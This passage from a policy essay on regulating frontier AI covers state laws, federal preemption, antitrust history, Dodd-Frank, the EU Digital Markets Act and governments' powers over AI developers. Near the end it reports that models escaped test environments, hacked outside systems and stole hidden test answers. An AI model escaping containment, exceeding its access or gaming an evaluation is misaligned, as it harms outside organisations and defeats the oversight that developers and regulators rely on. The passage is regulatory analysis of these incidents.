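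The amendments also require large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services and pay for the scheme, and they let the department write further rules on reporting and publication. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The department's new AI office opened its registration portal in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit for the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

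Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul has since said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". California had dropped that requirement. New York may need a new statute to impose it, because the power to demand more reports does not clearly include the power to dictate how developers build their systems. Still, officials now have staff and a register of companies to work with.

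### Washington tries to override the states

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to that summer's budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that in November House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, and that President Trump campaigned for the idea. That attempt also failed, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

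Trump then used executive power against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that an order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that federal regulation overrides certain state AI rules where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

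Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any judge had ruled on it. The act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were not the only reason for the change, because Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law and legislators had already postponed it.

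SB 53 and the RAISE Act have fared better. In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft Great American AI Act that would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged that its preemption of state law made it harmful overall. Bullock also observed that officials in Washington who had dismissed the risks began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April.

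Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of California's and New York's laws, and the bill would have stopped California from restoring the audits it dropped. On 19 November, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten along those lines before Democrats take over the House in January. No federal statute yet overrides either state's law.

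Some in the industry want neither the states nor the federal government to write new rules. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. According to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, he supports preemption without new federal protections and would let courts deal with any harm under existing law on fraud and defective products. By Shavell's tests, that is reasonable for fraud but not for a catastrophe whose damages no developer could pay.

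The EU faced the same problem of conflicting local laws. The AI Act also limits what member states may add, but it replaced their separate rules with common duties. The moratorium that the US Senate rejected would have restricted state laws without setting federal rules to replace them.

### Did the rules misjudge the technology or burden small firms?

The best example of lawmakers misjudging AI is the AI Act's first draft, which contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. Definitions were also changing. Neuillé points out that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, during the EU's final negotiations. But the Act took so long to pass that legislators could still fix it, and if the EU had moved faster, the law would have been obsolete.

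Thresholds based on computing power could go out of date too. Critics of SB 1047 warned that its threshold might come to cover routine models while missing dangerous ones that developers had trained more efficiently, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final bill partly answered them by allowing a state agency to change the number of operations from 2027, though not to use another measure or lower the $100 million cost. SB 53, which replaced that bill, is harder to update because a state department can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature then has to pass. California's limit therefore can't change whenever the evidence does, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's ideal limit would.

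Duties to publish are less likely to become obsolete, because a developer describes whatever tests it currently uses. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is forming around published safety frameworks. Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027. However, a developer can comply fully while publishing a mediocre plan.

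Opponents also argue that state laws burden small companies most. The Free State Foundation (2026) warns that a company could in theory face 51 different laws on the same activity. Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* calls such fragmentation "a tax on experimentation". State legislators introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, according to Neuillé, although most bills never become law.

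This objection is weak against the frontier laws. A developer with revenue under $500 million is exempt from most of SB 53, even if it trains a frontier model. It must still report serious incidents and publish a short notice for each new model, with details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. New York's law is similar enough that complying with both should take little extra work. The objection is stronger against Colorado's original law and Europe's high-risk duties, which affect ordinary businesses that make or use software for hiring or lending.

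Exempting small developers also has a drawback, because they may have lobbyists by the time a legislature tries to regulate them. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need another law.

### Lobbying came sooner

Lawmakers who acted early still had to fight the industry. The European Parliament's proposed duty on every foundation model, SB 1047's penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, and New York's ban on dangerous releases were all dropped before they took effect. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as the end of a years-long lobbying battle, though the effort had begun less than two years before Newsom signed the bill. Google and Meta had lobbyists from the start, and younger companies could rely on the influence of politicians who wanted a local champion.

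The duties that did take effect have been harder to remove. Opponents of SB 1047 needed only a governor's veto to stop it, but removing SB 53 would require California to repeal it, a court to strike it down or Congress to override it, which Congress has so far declined to do. The obstacles that help an industry block a bill also protect a law once it is in force, which is an advantage of acting early.

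That advantage seems to depend on how quickly a law takes effect. SB 53 applied three months after Newsom signed it, and Europe's general-purpose duties applied a year after the AI Act entered into force, and both survived. Europe's main high-risk duties were due to apply after two years and Colorado's law after about twenty months, but lawmakers postponed or replaced them before they applied. A long delay gives companies time to prepare, but also time to lobby before anyone benefits from the rule.

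Four laws are too few to prove the point, and they differ in other ways. The high-risk duties and Colorado's law affected thousands of businesses, which had good reason to resist. The frontier laws affect only a handful of companies, and these had little to gain from repeal because, as California's legislature noted, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A ban on releasing dangerous models would have restricted them much more, and no Western legislature has yet kept one in a frontier AI law long enough to test whether it would last.

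## Have Western governments reined in powerful firms afterwards?

The United States has broken up several companies that dominated their industries, including Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone company AT&T in 1984. So a government bound by independent courts can act against an entrenched firm, though it usually takes years. The AT&T breakup came nine years after the government sued, whereas China fined Alibaba less than four months after opening its investigation.

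Both cases rested on the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it illegal to monopolise a trade. But a company may lawfully become a monopoly by selling a better product, so the government has to prove that the company won or kept its position by shutting out competitors.

### Standard Oil and AT&T

By about 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined around 90% of America's oil. Railways gave it secret discounts, and it bought or ruined most of its rivals. Ohio sued in 1890 and won two years later, but Standard Oil regrouped under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more lenient. The federal government did little until the journalist Ida Tarbell published a long exposé of the company in a popular magazine between 1902 and 1904. Federal investigators confirmed the secret railway rates in 1906, and President Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued that November.

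In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies. Its shareholders received stock in all of them, so the same people owned every company, and Rockefeller grew richer as the shares rose. Competition between the companies developed slowly. Standard Oil's share of refining had already dropped to about two-thirds by 1911, largely because of new oil fields, so the break-up only partly explains the competition that followed.

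The breakup of Standard Oil also did nothing to make oil products safer. In 1924 the largest of the 34 resulting companies, Standard Oil of New Jersey, joined General Motors in founding the company that sold lead additives for petrol. Lead from petrol is one of the harms in Collingridge's example of the car.

AT&T was an even harder target. In the 1970s it ran most local telephone service in America and nearly all long-distance service, made its own equipment, and employed about a million people in almost every part of the country. Few companies have ever scored higher on Callander's measures of political power (voters, geographic spread, public sympathy and money). AT&T's service was also widely admired.

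The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974 after competitors complained. MCI, a small company that wanted to sell long-distance calls, said AT&T would not connect it fairly to local lines, and equipment makers had similar grievances. AT&T asked Congress for a law protecting its position. Well over a hundred members sponsored the bill, but it never passed. In 1981 several members of President Reagan's cabinet wanted to drop the case, and the Defense Department argued that national security depended on a single telephone network. William Baxter, the official in charge, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". That September the judge refused to dismiss the case and said the government's evidence showed violations. AT&T settled four months later.

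The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones, and kept long distance and manufacturing. The settlement also freed AT&T to enter the computer business, which an earlier court decree had forbidden. Its share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to a little over half by the mid-1990s. Long-distance prices also fell, partly because regulators changed the fees that long-distance companies paid for local connections, but many households paid more for local service. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies had bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and had taken AT&T's name.

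### Microsoft and Google

In the late 1990s, more than 90% of personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because programmers might write software for the browser instead of Windows. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and pressed computer makers not to promote Netscape's. Netscape and other rivals complained, and the Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998.

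The trial judge ordered Microsoft split in two in June 2000. A year later an appeals court unanimously agreed that Microsoft had broken the law, but it threw out the break-up order and removed the judge from the case, partly because he had talked to reporters about the case. George W. Bush had become president by then, and his administration announced in September 2001 that it would no longer seek a break-up. It settled with Microsoft in November.

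Microsoft had to let computer makers promote rival software and share technical information that rivals needed. These requirements did not save Netscape, which had sold itself to AOL. Microsoft later paid AOL $750 million to settle a private lawsuit over Netscape's browser, but by then most people were using Microsoft's browser, and Windows remained the dominant operating system on personal computers. Some people think the case made Microsoft too cautious to crush the young Google. That is plausible but nearly impossible to test, since Microsoft might have failed at web search anyway.

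The Justice Department sued Google under the same law in October 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the department, had investigated Google's search business from 2011 to early 2013 without suing over it. By the time of the lawsuit, Google handled about 90% of American searches and was paying Apple, Samsung, browser makers and others more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine. Most people never change a default, so rivals struggled to get the users, and therefore the data, that they needed to improve.

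Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, and set the remedies in September 2025. He barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement. Two of his reasons bear on whether governments can act late. Chatbots had begun to compete with search while the case was in court, so he was wary of imposing a drastic remedy on a market that was already changing by itself. Banning the payments would also have badly hurt some of the companies receiving them, such as the maker of the Firefox browser. These companies had come to depend on the money after years of illegal contracts, which is a clear example of economic entrenchment.

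Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The government wants the appeals court to keep the verdict but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that state enforcers warned Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

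The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They disagree about what the existing order means, and Google has complained to the trial court that enforcers want measures that go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. It is too early to say whether the remedies have helped competitors.

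A second case, about the software that places advertisements on websites, has gone much the same way. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google in 2025, but in an order published in September 2026 she refused to make it sell any of that business. She imposed conduct rules meant to limit how far Google can favour itself over rival providers, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law and left it with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs for the government in both cases, but the description of the outcome is fair. No US court has broken up a dominant technology company since AT&T.

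### Meta and the cost of waiting

Facebook, now called Meta, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. The FTC reviewed both purchases and did not block them. In December 2020 it sued to undo them, arguing that Facebook had bought companies it was afraid of competing with. A judge dismissed the first complaint in June 2021 but allowed a revised one to proceed, and the trial began in April 2025.

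The FTC lost that November. It had to show that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial. It defined the market as "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. That definition left out TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg decided that people used them as substitutes for Facebook and Instagram, so the market was much bigger than the FTC claimed and Meta did not monopolise it. The FTC has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) covers its arguments). Meta has told the court that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

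If TikTok really did end Meta's dominance, the market solved the problem and the government should have lost this case. But the purchases may still have done harm in the years before TikTok took off, when an independent Instagram might have competed with Facebook on privacy or on the number of ads. The court didn't have to decide whether they had. In a market that changes this fast, a government that waits for proof of dominance may have outdated evidence by the time it gets to trial.

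The table shows the years from the government's lawsuit to the remedy, or to the ruling in Meta's case. It also lists an earlier occasion when officials challenged or examined the company.

| Company | Earlier challenge | Lawsuit | Outcome | Years | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Ohio lawsuit, 1890 | 1906 | 1911 | 4½ | Split into 34 companies |
| AT&T | Federal lawsuit, 1949 | 1974 | 1984 | 9 | Lost its local telephone companies |
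| Microsoft | FTC inquiry, 1990 | 1998 | 2001 | 3½ | Conduct rules |
| Google (search) | FTC inquiry, 2011 | 2020 | 2025, on appeal | 5 | Conduct rules and data sharing |
| Meta | FTC review of Instagram, 2012 | 2020 | 2025, on appeal | 5 | None |

All five firms had kept their main business intact after the earlier encounter. The time from that encounter to an outcome ranged from 11 years for Microsoft to 35 years for AT&T.

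### Finance after 2008

Antitrust enforcers could use an existing law, but after the 2008 financial crisis Congress had to pass a new one against the wishes of one of the richest industries in the country. The 2008 case is much closer to the situation that worries Callander.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and other lenders sold millions of mortgages to people who could not repay them, then packaged the loans into securities and sold those to investors around the world. When house prices fell, the securities lost value and large institutions began to fail. In July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act. It made big banks pass regular stress tests, made much derivatives trading more transparent, and restricted banks from speculating with their own money. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau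 to oversee mortgages, credit cards and other loans.

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed the bureau in 2007, before the crisis, when it had little chance of passing. The crisis improved its chances. Voters who had ignored mortgage regulation were losing homes and jobs. Banks found it harder to claim publicly that they could manage their own risks, and their need for a $700 billion government rescue fund had made them unpopular and dependent on the government. Legislators could see which products had done the damage, so they no longer faced Collingridge's prediction problem. The 2008 election also gave large majorities to the party that was keener on regulation. Because the election took place during the crisis, it is difficult to say how much the crisis or the new majorities would have achieved alone.

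Even then, some lobbies won. Car dealers arrange a large share of American car loans, but Congress exempted most of them from the new bureau's oversight. Every congressional district has dealers, who are often prominent local employers, and hardly anyone blamed them for the crash. This fits Callander's point that votes and geography can count for more than wealth. The biggest banks won on the question that mattered most to them. The Senate voted 61 to 33 against an amendment that would have capped their size and forced the largest to shrink. Several had grown during the crisis by taking over failing rivals, sometimes with the government's encouragement.

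The industry regained some of its freedom as public attention faded. Dodd-Frank left regulators to write about 400 detailed rules, and three years later they had finished only around 40% of them. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of a limit on banks' derivatives trading through a spending bill needed to keep the government open. A 2018 law, passed with votes from both parties, raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the failure partly on the weaker supervision that followed the 2018 law, along with the bank's poor management.

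By its own count, the consumer bureau had returned about $21 billion to consumers by February 2025, when the Trump administration told it to stop most of its work. Officials then tried to dismiss most of the staff, which led to a court fight. That July, Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by nearly half.

The industry has weakened Dodd-Frank, but much of it is still in force, including stress tests for the largest banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has proved more fragile because it depends on who runs it. A hostile president can stop enforcement without changing the bureau's statute.

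### Europe's hybrid

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties before any particular abuse, but only for companies that are already dominant. Ordinary antitrust law requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to prove in each case that a company is dominant and has abused its position. The DMA presumes that a platform is a "gatekeeper" if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gatekeepers then have six months to comply with the DMA's rules. For example, they may not rank their own services above competitors', and they must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

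The European Commission has named seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. It proposed the law in December 2020, and the first duties applied in March 2024, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Commission found that rival browsers had gained users because phones now offer a choice of browser, that new app stores had opened, and that more than 40 companies were using new rights to move customers' data between services. It also argued that separate antitrust cases would have taken far longer to achieve the same changes.

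The Commission was assessing its own work, but its record with Google supports the claim about speed. It opened an antitrust case over Google's favouring its own shopping service in November 2010 and issued a fine in June 2017, about six and a half years later. Under the DMA, it opened an investigation of similar favouritism in March 2024 and fined Google in July 2026, about 28 months later. The 2017 fine does not seem to have settled the matter, since nine years afterwards the Commission was still objecting to how Google displayed its own shopping results.

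The European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting developers who sell through its app store (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google had 60 days to comply or risk further payments of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. It replied that the rules were forcing it to remove features that Europeans love. Foo's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* puts Google's total EU antitrust penalties at €10.38 billion over nearly two decades. Its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, so about 11 days' revenue would cover all six fines. The threat of repeated payments probably worries Google more than the fines do, and it had already begun testing changes before the decision.

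Apple and Meta received the first fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) in April 2025. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from steering customers to outside offers, and Meta €200 million for not offering a version of its services that uses less personal data (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). Both companies appealed. Meta called the decision "both incorrect and unlawful" (Belga News Agency, *Meta appeals €200 million EU fine over data practices*).

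Apple and Meta also made some concessions. Meta agreed to let EU users choose less personalised advertising from January 2026, which the European Commission (2025) said was the first such choice on Meta's social networks. In August 2026, two and a half years after the duties began to apply, Apple (2026) announced new terms for European developers, effective from October. It said these would resolve its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative app distribution. *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple dropped a per-installation fee and cut its commission on in-app purchases to 26%.

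The companies have had little success challenging the law itself. The EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its status as a gatekeeper for its app store and iPhone software, according to SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026). Meta did better in June 2026, when the court annulled its designation for Facebook Marketplace but left Messenger covered, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* reports. But the Commission had already released Marketplace from the rules a year earlier.

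Consumer groups think compliance is still poor. *Cosmetic compliance*, published in November 2026 by the European consumer organisation BEUC, says that six of the seven gatekeepers probably still break the rules far too often. It accuses most of them of designing screens that discourage people from choosing a rival, and says that several stall on the duties closest to their main source of profit, such as those on Meta's use of personal data. BEUC is not neutral, since it had itself submitted the evidence to the Commission. But the Commission's own review says that some gatekeepers have adopted approaches that "may delay or limit effective implementation".

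The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European action against American technology companies, and after the Google decision the US trade representative said the EU was targeting the most competitive of them. In Callander's account, an industry persuades its own government to leave it alone. A company with a powerful home government can also put pressure on foreign governments, even where it has no voters to offer them.

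### When late action works

The government's biggest advantage in the antitrust cases was that Congress had passed the Sherman Act before any of the five lawsuits, so the companies could not escape by blocking a bill. AT&T could win over members of Congress and cabinet secretaries and still lose, because the decision lay with a judge and an official who wanted to continue the case. But a new administration can settle a case it inherits, as George W. Bush's did with Microsoft. The Google search case has so far survived two changes of president.

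Rival companies supplied much of the evidence and pressure in these cases. MCI fought AT&T, and Netscape fought Microsoft. Competitors know the industry and stand to gain from a remedy, which solves part of the problem Olson described, that ordinary people each lose too little to organise. But competitors have much less reason to complain about a danger to the public, particularly if they are creating the same danger themselves.

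Public anger mattered in the case against Standard Oil and was essential to passing Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis, but it was not the main force behind the AT&T or Microsoft cases. Courts can act against a popular company, but legislatures seem to need public anger, at least when the industry opposes them, and that anger usually requires visible harm. The 1938 drug law and China's campaign against peer-to-peer lending also followed visible harm. Dodd-Frank's later history suggests that laws passed in anger are vulnerable to being weakened once the anger fades.

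None of these remedies undid the harm that had already occurred. Standard Oil's ruined competitors did not return, nor did Netscape, and no remedy can now restore the competition that an independent Instagram might have provided in the 2010s. The crisis of 2008 eliminated almost nine million American jobs and led to millions of foreclosures, and Dodd-Frank could only make a repetition less likely. In the earlier example of a technology with unknown harms, release was worthwhile only if the government could withdraw the technology after the first of two periods. If a lawsuit lasts through the second period, society is no better off than if withdrawal had been impossible, even if the government wins.

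Antitrust is unusually slow, even among actions taken after a firm has grown powerful, because the government must reconstruct years of conduct and argue about its economic effects. A regulator with a clear power to recall an unsafe product can move within days, so these timetables don't predict well how long an AI recall would take. They better indicate how long it might take to make an AI company less dominant.

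The famous cases are also a biased sample because they leave out companies that nobody sued, including any with enough influence to prevent a lawsuit. An FTC inquiry later found that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made 616 acquisitions worth more than $1 million each from 2010 to 2019 without having to report them under US merger rules. Most were probably harmless, but no one checked at the time. Failed cases are also easily forgotten. In January 1982, the Justice Department dropped a 13-year monopoly case against the computer maker IBM on the same day that AT&T agreed to be broken up.

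The sample may also leave out some successes, because companies sometimes change their behaviour to avoid being sued. Nobody has counted either group, so we can't calculate a success rate from two break-ups in five cases.

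## What can a government still do once a frontier developer is established?

The US government took years to break up Standard Oil and AT&T, but in June 2026 it cut off all users' access to two AI models in one evening. It could act that quickly because it was stopping a product and leaving the company intact. Interrupting a frontier developer's product can be easy even when breaking up the developer would be very hard. How much an interruption achieves depends on what has already left the developer's servers.

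### How established the developers are

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, more than twice what Ant had hoped to raise in 2020. It was the largest share sale on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The Chinese authorities stopped Ant by suspending its listing at the last minute, but the US securities regulator cannot block a share sale just because it objects to the company's product. Its job is to check what a company tells investors.

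Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined capital spend of up to $740 billion in 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of the money pays for AI data centres, so a law that sharply restricted frontier models would also hurt builders, chipmakers, power companies and lenders.

Users depend on the developers too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable 5, then only days old, as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic has also announced that the Indian technology firm TCS will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that another contractor, DXC, will build it into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Most of these customers could switch to a competitor's model, at some cost, so they depend more on having a frontier model than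 on Anthropic.

The developers' position is strong but could change. On 5 November the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, and chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Anthropic's shares dropped below their offer price within a week of the listing, though by 4 December they were about 45% above it, Fortune reported. OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months, and it reportedly made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. A company that loses money this fast needs patient investors. A falling market could make such a company easier to regulate, or could make governments afraid that regulation would cause it to fail. China relaxed its crackdown in 2022 partly because the economy was weak.

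Some people ask whether a developer is "too big to fail", meaning that its collapse would do so much damage that a government would rescue it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for the company's computing, then said that it was not seeking one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a rescue because America had at least five frontier developers and others would replace any that failed.

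Sacks is probably right that competitors could replace a failed developer's service, since they sell close substitutes. But the failure of a big tenant could also leave data centres with loans and no income, and by late October 2026 five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count. "Too big to fail" describes the building boom better than any one developer. Needing a rescue would also weaken a developer politically, as it weakened the banks in 2008.

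### Switching off a hosted model

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone late that night (Fortune, 2026).

Officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw minor, and said that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities without a workaround. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but it complied. The department lifted the export controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced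 Mythos and Fable models*.

The legal basis for the controls was weak. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the department treated online access to a model as an export, although it had said in published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not one. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but the controls lasted only 18 days, which gave a court little time to rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warns that without broader safety rules, the department may be left with only private, one-off orders like this one, which do not inform the public of the danger.

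The probability that an industry blocks a withdrawal, q in the earlier example, was close to zero for this decision, despite the hundreds of millions of users. But the episode tested only whether a developer could resist a president who wanted to act, not whether an industry could persuade a president to leave it alone.

Switching off a hosted model stops people from using it but does little else. Customers keep the software it wrote for them and any vulnerabilities it found in other people's software. A competitor may already have trained its own model on the answers. The trained parameters also still exist, and anyone who stole a copy could run the model despite an order from the Commerce Department.

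### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer cannot shut off an open-weight model after releasing it, because anyone who has downloaded the model's files can run them without contacting the developer again. The developer also cannot correct those copies or see what their owners do with them. Owners can retrain a copy to stop it refusing dangerous requests, which costs far less than the original training.

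A government could still make such a model less common by ordering cloud companies to stop hosting it and websites to stop distributing it. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each (the figures are illustrative). The files take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires about that much fast memory, or roughly eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would rent those chips from a cloud company.

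Law-abiding businesses would comply, but the main worry is that a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service with one rack of servers would keep its copy. The amount of hardware needed also tends to fall, because engineers keep finding ways to get similar performance from smaller models.

### Fines and market bans

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In late November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, 3% of which is $1.5 billion. OpenAI reportedly lost that much about every 13 days in the third quarter. A fine cannot undo a harm, so it works only if the prospect of further fines changes what the company does next. Investors who already accept losses on this scale may not be very worried by one.

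The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. Italy's privacy authority did something similar in spring 2023, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with clearer privacy notices and an age check. As with Fable 5, authorities obtained changes to the product and users regained access.

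A market ban protects people from a product sold to them, but it does much less to protect a European company from an AI agent that attacks it from a server in Texas. The European Commission is now investigating a similar case.

### Europe's first test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The Next Web reports that they did this to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing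 and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

In both cases, the harm resulted from the developers' own testing, before any deployment. A government that waited until deployment to regulate would have acted too late. Cutting off customers' access would not have helped either, because no customer was involved.

The AI Act began requiring developers to assess and reduce systemic risks in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce that duty until 2 August 2026. Earlier in 2026, while the Commission still lacked that power, Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that once the enforcement powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", IAPP reported. After months of requests, Anthropic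 agreed in June to share the model. The approaching deadline may have helped, but nobody outside the talks can tell how much.

The Commission was already talking to both companies about the incidents by 31 July. They handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient. In October it sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can no longer ignore such a letter, because refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer is punishable in itself.

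Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed. The Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models not yet on the market, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that neither category clearly fits a model that was supposed to stay inside a closed test but attacked real systems.

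Some lawyers say the exemption covers the developers' tests. The plain wording supports them, because the developers did not set out to test anything in the real world. But the Commission can point out that the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. That word would mean very little if everything before the sale were exempt. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also be harder to claim for any model already on sale in Europe when the test took place.

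The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, but a court might still prefer the literal one. The companies can also argue from the timing, because OpenAI's breach came before the Commission had any power to fine. Didi accepted its fine despite a similar timing problem, but OpenAI can go to court.

Penalizing an American AI developer could bring the same US tariff threats as July's fine for Google, which adds to the pressure on the European Commission. Even so, the Commission has moved from talks to being close to opening formal proceedings in about four months. It spent more than six years on its first Google shopping case.

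### Asking a court to stop development

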